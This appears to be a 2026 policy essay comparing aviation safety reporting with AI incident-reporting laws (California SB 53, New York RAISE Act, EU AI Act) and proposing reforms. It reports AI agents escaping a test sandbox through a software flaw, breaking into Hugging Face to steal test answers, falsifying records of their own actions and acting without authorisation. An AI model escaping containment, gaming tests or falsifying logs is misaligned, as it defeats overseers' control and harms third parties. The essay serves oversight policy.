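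The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current conditions for the waiver. A pilot must meet all of them.

| Subject | The FAA waives the penalty only if |
|---|---|
| Intent | The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate |
| Seriousness | It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent |
| Earlier violations | The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years |
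| Time | The pilot can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have |

The FAA waives only fines and suspensions of a pilot's licence. It can still record that the pilot broke a rule, and that finding can rule out another waiver for five years. But she can file as many reports as she likes, and the FAA can't use them against her unless they concern a crime or an accident. Neither protection binds her employer or someone who sues her.

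The original waiver was broader, but the FAA narrowed it in 1979 after a controversy over whether reporters needed it at all. Reynard thinks keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules.

The words "or should have" in the time limit would also suit AI, because a lab that failed to look for problems could then lose its protection.

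In the reporting inequality, use immunity keeps C, the cost of reporting, close to zero. The waiver protects the pilot in case the FAA learns of her error some other way. Suppose a suspension would cost her $20,000 in lost pay. Filing the form saves her $6,000 on average if the FAA has a 30 percent chance of learning of the error without her report, but only $200 if the chance is 1 percent.

Many people file reports even when they have no penalty to avoid. Linda Connell, a later director of the system, told AOPA that about 42 percent of reports don't involve anyone breaking a rule. Those reporters presumably want someone to fix the hazard.

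### Airline programmes and flight data

Many airlines also run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' union. An airline can investigate a report in detail because it knows its own aircraft, routes and training. But NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that companies may be tempted to suppress findings that put them at a competitive disadvantage. If an airline keeps its reports to itself, its competitors may not learn about the hazards it has found, as happened to TWA in 1974. Most airline programmes therefore support sharing their reports with NASA.

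Flight data come from aircraft recorders, which log speed and altitude, and from radar, which shows how close two aircraft came. The FAA and the industry pool some of these data with airline reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. The machines record events that nobody noticed or wanted to report, but the data can't show why a pilot misunderstood an instruction. For AI, the equivalent would be records of what agents did, while an engineer could report why a test machine was connected to the internet.

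### Evidence that the system works

The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. People report more when they trust the system, know about it or fear a penalty. The FAA warns that the reports are mostly unverified and should not generally be used to determine trends. When reports to a separate programme monitored by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined in 2025, the foundation could not tell whether safety had improved or fewer employees were taking part, according to AIN.

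It is also impossible to say how many crashes the system has prevented, because other changes made flying safer too. After the TWA crash, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* reports that this device and its successor helped reduce crashes of this kind from one in every 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million. The FAA also changed its charts and the wording of its clearances, and engines, training and weather forecasts improved.

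There is better evidence that individual reports lead to repairs. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the 130 alerts from the first quarter. Years later, pilots reported that mirrors at a solar power plant in California were reflecting blinding light into their cockpits. NASA issued an alert, the state's energy commission learned of the problem, and the plant's operators eventually moved the mirrors. The FAA had approved the plant, so its ordinary checks had not prevented the hazard.

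### What Boeing did not disclose about the 737 MAX

The reporting system depends on someone who knows about a hazard deciding to report it. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the people with the most important information worked for the manufacturer. Boeing had added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. In 2016, Boeing's technical pilots learned that the software could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the FAA. They did not tell the agency's training specialists, who left MCAS out of their report on what pilots needed to learn. As a result, US airlines' manuals and training materials did not explain it.

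On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew regained control by switching off the motor that moved part of the tail, but their written reports left out this step. The next day, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft and crashed, killing 189 people. As in 1974, the later crew did not know what the earlier one had learned, although this time both worked for the same airline. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another sensor fault, killing 157.

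Boeing had also discovered in August 2017 that a warning meant to appear when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of these aircraft. It planned to fix the warning in a later software update and did not tell the FAA or the airlines for more than a year, until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing concluded that the missing warning did not affect safety, but the airlines could not judge this for themselves.

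Boeing had much more to gain from silence than a pilot who descends too low does. Requiring simulator training would have made the 737 MAX less attractive to buyers, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed such training. In 2021, after 346 people had died in 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Most of the money was compensation for airlines and victims' families, and the criminal fine was $243.6 million.

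Pilots could not fill this gap by reporting to NASA. After the Lion Air crash, some American pilots reported that their 737 MAX had unexpectedly pitched down, and one captain complained about the manual. But the events they described happened with the autopilot on, when MCAS does not operate. To find out what the software could do, someone needed Boeing's engineering records or its tests. AI labs also hold most of the information about their models, so a confidential channel for individuals cannot replace a duty on the company to report.

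### Warnings near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001. For years before the collision, people had reported the danger and machines had recorded it.

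The helicopter was following a route along the Potomac River that passed under the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) recounts that after a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. FAA managers did not adopt the idea, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The controllers also proposed marking danger areas as "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The FAA refused because it used that word only for places on the ground.

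Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gives several measures of the danger.

| Record | Period | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 | About 1.5 |
| Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an aeroplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Cockpit systems ordering a pilot to climb or descend to avoid a collision | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 |
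| Helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |

These records cover different periods and kinds of event, so dividing one by another would not give a reporting rate. But someone who read only the pilots' reports would have greatly underestimated how often helicopters and aeroplanes came close to each other.

The FAA did not use all of its data to look for this danger. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated system produced 874 reports of possible safety risks around the airport. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA also could not show that it had carried out the required annual reviews of the helicopter route.

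Some of the people who could have reduced the risk never received the warning. The army did not take part in the data-sharing programme. Its own safety system showed no near misses near the airport (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator learned of this, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA promptly tell everyone involved in such events and create a public database of close encounters based on an objective definition.

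Confidential reporting did collect concerns. Controllers filed 520 confidential reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023, even though some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. The FAA later failed to act on warnings about a route it had designed and traffic it controlled. FlightGlobal quotes Homendy calling this failure "stronger than an oversight".

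NASA could not have made the FAA move the route. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that NASA's system "does not monitor or demand corrective action", because taking sides might make people less willing to report. Some other body therefore has to check what happens to an alert. The NTSB's recommendations are a partial model, since the Transportation Department must by law answer them within 90 days but can refuse to follow them. A recipient of AI reports could likewise publish the date of each alert and whether the organisation responsible had replied, without identifying who sent the report.

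### How well the model fits AI labs

Anthropic's first three incidents in 2026 arose from a misunderstanding about internet access, similar to the one between pilots and controllers in the TWA case. Other labs used the same evaluator, Irregular, and could have learned from the first mistake. A neutral body that received an engineer's report of an open connection could have told them all to check their own connections.

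But a pilot who hides an error gains little beyond avoiding embarrassment and a penalty. A lab also has commercial reasons for silence, and limited immunity from a regulator would not remove most of them. The engineer who made the mistake is more like the pilot, but reporting it outside the company could expose the employer's secrets and end the engineer's career. Hooey states that NASA's system is not for whistleblowing, so an AI version would need separate legal protection for staff who report against their employer's wishes.

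Other people can also see pilots' errors. A controller may see an aircraft descend too low, and the other pilot in the cockpit almost certainly will, so the waiver is valuable as insurance. A dangerous-capability finding often leaves no trace outside the lab, so a promise to waive the penalty if someone else discovers it gives the lab little reason to report. Inspections and independent tests would make discovery more likely and the promise more attractive.

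Anonymity is also harder to protect when there are so few leading labs. NASA can hide a pilot among the thousands who file each month, but if a report comes from one of five labs, a reader has a 20 percent chance of guessing which one. If the report mentions a tool that only two of them use, the chance rises to 50 percent, and the name of an evaluator or the month of a test may identify the lab. Removing enough detail to protect the lab could make the warning useless to everyone else. The neutral body could combine several reports before publishing them, but this would delay the warnings.

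When anonymity fails, use immunity would still help. Other labs could learn from a report, and even if they all guessed who had sent it, a rule could stop the regulator from using it as evidence for a fine. The regulator could still investigate with evidence from elsewhere, as the FAA does.

The exclusions would matter even more for AI than for pilots. NASA's system does not protect reports of accidents or crimes, and an agent's break-in at a government server could easily count as either. A similar system for AI would therefore suit near misses, such as an open connection that no agent used, better than serious incidents like the Medicare break-in. If it did cover such incidents and copied the ten-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in by 22 August at the latest, since it had documented it by 12 August, and would have lost its protection by waiting until 10 September.

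The choice of recipient would be difficult too. CAISSI has technical staff and does not fine labs, but its informal reporting to the White House could make labs doubt that it would keep their reports confidential. A new body would avoid that problem but need to find people who understand the models and do not expect to work for the labs later. It would also need secure funding. The FAA pays for NASA's system, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that some people worried about cuts when NASA asked for public comments on it, though AOPA heard that this was only a routine review. A regulator or government that disliked what an AI reporting body revealed could weaken it by cutting its budget, unless the law guaranteed its funding for several years at a time.

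## Legal duties to report AI incidents

In aviation, confidential reporting supplements a legal duty to report. An airline must notify the NTSB immediately if one of its aircraft crashes, even if this harms its reputation. AI labs have few such duties. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents broke out of their limits. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only state with a law in force that required labs to report incidents, and state officials concluded that the law did not cover the attack.

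A reporting law has six main parts: the trigger (which events a company must report), the deadline, the recipient, the required content, the rules on passing reports to others, and the penalty for not reporting. These parts depend on one another. For example, a 72-hour deadline has no effect if the law doesn't require companies to report the event, and a detailed report does little good if the office that receives it isn't allowed to share it.

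### What the laws require

The American laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", which they define in essentially the same way. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and some of its details come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025. The table compares the first four parts of each law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU AI Act |
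|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
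| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency | The EU's AI Office |
| Required content | The date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | The same four items | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Relevant information about the incident and possible remedies |

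The California entries come from the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The New York entries draw on the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI. The code's shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

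If these laws had covered the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in well before it emailed Services Australia. Counting from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the break-in, the report would have been due on 15 August in New York or Illinois, 17 August under the European code and 27 August in California. But SB 53 only requires a lab to tell the authorities, so a lab could meet the deadline without warning the owner of the server its agent had entered. A duty to notify the victim within a few days would have helped Services Australia more than any of these deadlines.

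California's deadline runs from the day a lab discovers the incident, but that date is not one of the four things a report must contain. The state therefore cannot tell from the report whether it arrived on time or how long the lab took to notice the problem. The law also lacks the FAA's words "or should have", so the deadline never starts for a lab that doesn't search its records.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the state must produce a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. SB 53 has no quicker way to warn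 other labs.

The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the labs they cover. California can fine only labs with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The EU can fine a lab up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $10 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $300 million.

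In the earlier example, reporting cost the lab 9 and silence cost it 4 on average, given a 20 percent chance that the matter would come out. If the units are millions of dollars, California's fine raises the average cost of silence only to $4.2 million. A European fine of $300 million would raise it to $64 million.

### Findings about what a model can do

SB 53 requires large labs to disclose some dangerous-capability findings, though not as critical safety incidents, because nothing has happened yet. When a lab releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or the public, but it must then keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

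For models it uses internally, a large lab must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab chooses. Officials might therefore not learn of a serious finding about an unreleased model for three months.

Officials who receive one of these summaries might not be able to pass it on. The law's list of documents they may share includes incident reports but not these summaries, and only staff with a "specific need to know" may see them. The 9/11 Commission criticised the same need-to-know rule in intelligence agencies. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls restrictions of this kind confusing, since assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security. The danger of a leak justifies controlling who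 receives a summary, but not withholding it from federal testers who could check the finding.

### The Hugging Face breach under California law

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Arnold and Llerena, of the research organisation LawAI, compared these events with the four categories of critical safety incident.

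One category covers death or bodily injury that results from someone gaining unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds. The public accounts describe no theft of weights and no injuries, so this category does not apply. Even the theft of a lab's most capable model would not count unless it injured or killed someone.

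Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
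- evaded the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's agents attacked a company without human oversight and seem to have evaded OpenAI's control. But the damage was far below the threshold for this category, so it does not apply either. The category for loss of control also does not apply, because it requires death or bodily injury.

The remaining category, deception by the model, is the only one that does not require harm. It has several elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

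| Element | Reasons to think the breach meets it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means to solve the task |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | They bypassed the limits on their internet access | Breaking through a software flaw is not obviously deception |
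| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, not attacks on real companies | It was still a test of offensive hacking |
| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents attacked a real company without instructions | It was far removed from mass injury or $1 billion in damage |

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to meet. They accept that the agents' skill increases what could go wrong, but most improvements in AI do the same. The test also requires all four elements, which makes it much harder to pass than any single element. If a lawyer thought each element was 70 percent likely to apply, independently of the others, the chance that all four applied would be only 24 percent.

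At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

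Some of the best evidence of deception came out after the hearing. On 26 August, METR reported that the agents had practised falsifying the records of their own actions. This makes the first two elements look considerably stronger, because false records are a direct way to defeat monitoring. It supports the last element less, and that element was already the weakest.

A more basic fault in the definition is that a lab must decide whether an incident involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe before it knows whether it has to report. Often nobody can answer those questions without the information that a report would provide. The lab also makes this judgement itself, despite having an obvious interest in the answer.

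The three categories that require harm also apply mostly when the harm would be hard to hide. In those cases, q in the reporting inequality is already high, so the lab has less to gain from silence. The law does the least about cases where q is low, such as a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed.

SB 53's narrow scope was partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, late amendments limited some incident categories to actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes an earlier bill of his would have covered the breach, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed that bill. After the breach, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

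OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, but California's attorney general still sued the company over it in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

### The same breach under European law

The AI Act covers incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Does it fit the Hugging Face breach? |
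|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to someone's health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not, since Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models |
| A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Possibly, if the agents reached users' personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful, since the known financial harm was limited |

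On this reading, Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the breach. They add that European Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report the breach but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the act even covers a model that escapes during testing.

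OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office anyway. It did not formally report at least two other cases, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). In one, its agents used a German-language website as a message board. In the other, independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. An unclear reporting trigger makes it easy for a lab to do this and leave out a case without admitting that it broke the law.

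The EU AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and the three incidents that Anthropic had disclosed in July. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models. Euronews, as well as Fischer and Presta, call this an investigation.

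The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

This ability to request more information is probably the European system's main advantage over California's. SB 53 requires officials to review a lab's report and allows the lab to amend it, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand further details. California may therefore get nothing beyond a thin initial report, whereas the AI Office can use one to start an inquiry.

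### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, after Anthropic revealed that its agents had submitted visa applications, the White House tried to get faster reports without a new law. The leaders of its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour immediately and warned that the government would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

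The demand does not appear to rest on any statute requiring labs to report. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and President Trump has described a related agreement with AI companies as only "morally binding". The government can still penalize a lab that ignores the demand, for instance by withholding contracts or opening an investigation under other laws. A lab may therefore comply, but neither the lab nor the public can know in advance what the penalty for not reporting would be.

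The demand also lacks most of the parts of a reporting law. "Unauthorised behaviour" could mean anything from a break-in to an agent that opens the wrong web page. If companies interpret it differently, the government will receive reports it cannot compare.

Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (ways to make a model ignore its safety rules). This should at least settle who receives the reports. With a defence official in charge, labs may worry that the government will use their findings to mount attacks, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, or until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI.

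### Proposals to repair the laws

Arnold and Llerena proposed better laws within weeks of the breach. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, followed in September with seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). In November, the Carnegie Endowment think tank published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how California should implement SB 53. The report describes the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy. On that view, a definition that leaves out the most informative incident of the year is a serious problem.

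GovAI would require labs to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. SB 53 does not exclude internal use, and labs must state in their reports whether an incident involved it, but most internal events don't qualify because the law requires harm. Arnold and Llerena expect labs to be the first users of their most capable models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They would require a report when an event is likely to change what governments or the public understand about the risks, because it was unexpected, revealed an advanced capability in biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure.

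That is a sensible purpose for the law, but using it as the test for reporting would again require a busy engineer to judge how important an event was before reporting it. A better trigger would use facts staff can check quickly. For example, the law could require a report whenever an agent enters a computer system that its operator has not authorised it to use. This rule would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare, Anthropic's first three incidents and the Gemini hacks, without anyone having to decide whether a model had been deceptive.

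Labs can investigate an old incident only if they still have the records, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data they must keep. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months, so a lab that deleted its test records after 90 days would have lost the evidence. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping records, though storing them for billions of runs would be expensive. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would help victims who find an intruder in their logs but cannot tell who operates it.

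METR's work at OpenAI depended on the company's consent. GovAI's proposal for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses would address this weakness. Arnold and Llerena write that an investigator should be able to answer questions such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, whether there were earlier warnings, and how quickly OpenAI detected the breach and alerted those affected. METR's agreed scope excluded several of these questions. An agency with a legal right to investigate could set the questions itself.

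Somebody also needs the power to change the rules as the technology changes. New York's law lets its new office make rules, which could at least clarify what counts as deception. California has less flexibility. When Mission Local asked about the law's failure to cover the breach, Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law's required yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the companies that develop one, not the definition of a critical safety incident. The review's recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

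Even with a better definition of an incident, the laws would cover only some AI systems. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and New York uses the same threshold. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the amount of computing is a poor measure of the risk from agents. They would consider how independently an agent works, where people use it and which tools it has. They cite University of Toronto research from June 2026 showing that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model often can't see what it does on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang want the businesses that deploy it to report incidents too.

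Under GovAI's last recommendation, labs would have to plan how to fix a failure after it was reported, somebody would check that they had fixed it, and other labs would learn from it. The FAA's inaction on the helicopter route near Reagan airport shows why someone needs to be responsible for the follow-up.

### Objections to broader duties

One objection is that a broad law would bury regulators in trivial reports. The number of reports would depend heavily on the law's wording. Anthropic's widest search of its records flagged millions with signs of internet access but found only four serious incidents. A duty to report every such sign would be useless, but a duty to report unauthorised entry into other people's systems would have produced a handful of reports.

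An office with enough staff can also handle a large volume of reports. NASA's aviation system handles thousands a month. Finding people who understand the reports may be harder. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states will often have the resources and expertise to deal with threats to national security, and recommend that states share reports of such threats with the federal government. Singer and colleagues say one choice California must make early is how to sort incident reports, because this will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

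Another objection is that reporting burdens companies. Filling in forms during an emergency takes staff away from containing the damage, and a single breach might soon require reports to three states and the EU, each with its own deadline. Arnold and Llerena would let a lab send a simple notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards. They would accept periodic reports for many events that are not urgent. This is reasonable for reports to a regulator, but it should not delay the warning to a victim whose system is still open to attack.

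A federal standard would be a fairly easy remedy for duplicate reporting. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own, and the law firm Davis Polk says New York's office can also approve federal alternatives. Congress or a federal agency would first have to create such a standard.

The most serious objection is that labs may test less if they must report what they find. Polinsky and Shavell's model supports this worry, and SB 53 does little to prevent it. A large lab must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a lab that does fewer assessments has less to send. Arnold and Llerena would address this by setting minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a lab could not avoid bad news by skipping them. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that searching thoroughly would do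 a lab less damage.

Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and propose making reports less burdensome to submit. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour for early and candid reports.

Arnold and Llerena point out that under a purely voluntary system, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Requiring every lab to report reduces that disadvantage, provided that someone can find out which labs are ignoring the requirement.

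### Audits and the chance of discovery

An auditor can check whether a lab has reported its incidents by comparing the lab's internal list with the reports it has filed. This takes little technical skill and would catch a lab that hid an incident it knew about. In the running example, the lab reports only if the chance of exposure is above 45 percent, and without an audit that chance is 20 percent. If an audit has an independent 40 percent chance of uncovering the incident, the total rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 52 percent, and the lab is better off reporting.

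Incidents that the lab has missed are much harder to find. An auditor reading randomly chosen runs from the 141,006 in Anthropic's first review would need to read about 55,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six problem runs. Auditors will therefore need software to search the records. They should also test the lab's own monitoring, for example by planting a few staged incidents in its records and counting how many the lab notices.

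SB 53 requires large labs to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not require audits. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required annual independent audits. Illinois will be the first state to require them, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord on advanced AI that included audits but set no dates. In early December they agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a schedule for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

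The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could hire one in December and still have no completed audit a year later. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did. An audit raises the chance of exposure only if its findings reach someone outside the company. If the auditor reports a hidden incident only to the board, the directors face the same choice the lab's managers did about whether to disclose it.

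California's SB 53 offers a way to make such promises enforceable. It requires each large lab to publish a safety framework and fines the lab for failing to follow it. If a lab's framework included a yearly audit, with a completion date and a requirement that the auditor send serious findings to the state, the lab could be fined up to $1 million for breaking that commitment. The lab could later remove the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

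## Protecting those who report from lawsuits, regulators and employers

A lab that reports an incident gives other people material to use against it. American courts usually let a plaintiff quote a company's own written statements, so a line such as "our staff had seen warning signs since May" could decide a case. A regulator can treat the report as grounds for an investigation. If the lab sends the report to competitors, someone may accuse them all of colluding. An employee who sends it without permission may lose their job. These risks all add to C, what someone stands to lose by reporting.

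Fear of lawsuits can also limit how much companies learn from incidents. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give the people suing it a security firm's report on the breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to put their findings in writing. An AI lab that follows such advice has less information to share with anyone, including its own engineers.

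### Three legal actions against labs

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit relies on statements the leaders volunteered, but these were opinions about policy, not reports of incidents.

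The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC did not need voluntary reports as evidence, because a subpoena forces a company to hand over its records. But its investigation began in the summer, when both companies were publishing accounts of their incidents, and it may have learned from those accounts what to ask for.

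California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI itself had announced. OpenAI had also let METR publish the finding that OpenAI's agents practised falsifying records, which would help anyone trying to prove that its safeguards were inadequate. But Hugging Face seems to have detected the intrusion on its own, so the state could probably have sued even if OpenAI had said nothing.

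As far as is known, none of these actions used a confidential incident report against the company that sent it. They could still discourage reporting, because the two labs that the FTC confirmed subpoenaing had also published the most about their incidents. Their openness may not have been why the FTC subpoenaed them, since both are prominent and the FTC said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony.

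### The 2015 cybersecurity act

The closest American model for protecting labs is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Before it passed, the Justice Department had said in guidance that it would not prosecute companies for sharing information about hacking. Companies were still uneasy because this left too much to prosecutors' discretion, according to the think tank FDD (2025). Congress therefore put the protection into law.

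Sharing under the act is voluntary. A company that finds a "cyber threat indicator", such as a software flaw or a method of attack, first removes personal information unrelated to the threat. It can then send the indicator to other companies, or to the government through a system at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). That system automatically forwards it to six other parts of the government, including the Defense Department.

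The table applies the text of Congress's *Cybersecurity Act of 2015* to a lab whose own agent did the hacking.

| Danger to the company | What the act provides | What could still happen to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss any suit "for the sharing or receipt" of the information | The victim sues over the break-in |
| Regulators | No government may use the information to regulate a company's "lawful activities" | A regulator argues that the break-in was unlawful |
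| Prosecution | Federal agencies may use the information only for listed purposes | Prosecutors use it, because the list includes computer crime |
| Publicity | Public records laws do not apply to the information | The victim tells the press |
| Loss of secrets | Sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection | A court orders the lab to produce other records |
| Competition law | Companies may exchange information and help each other against a threat | Someone sues over an agreement that goes beyond this |

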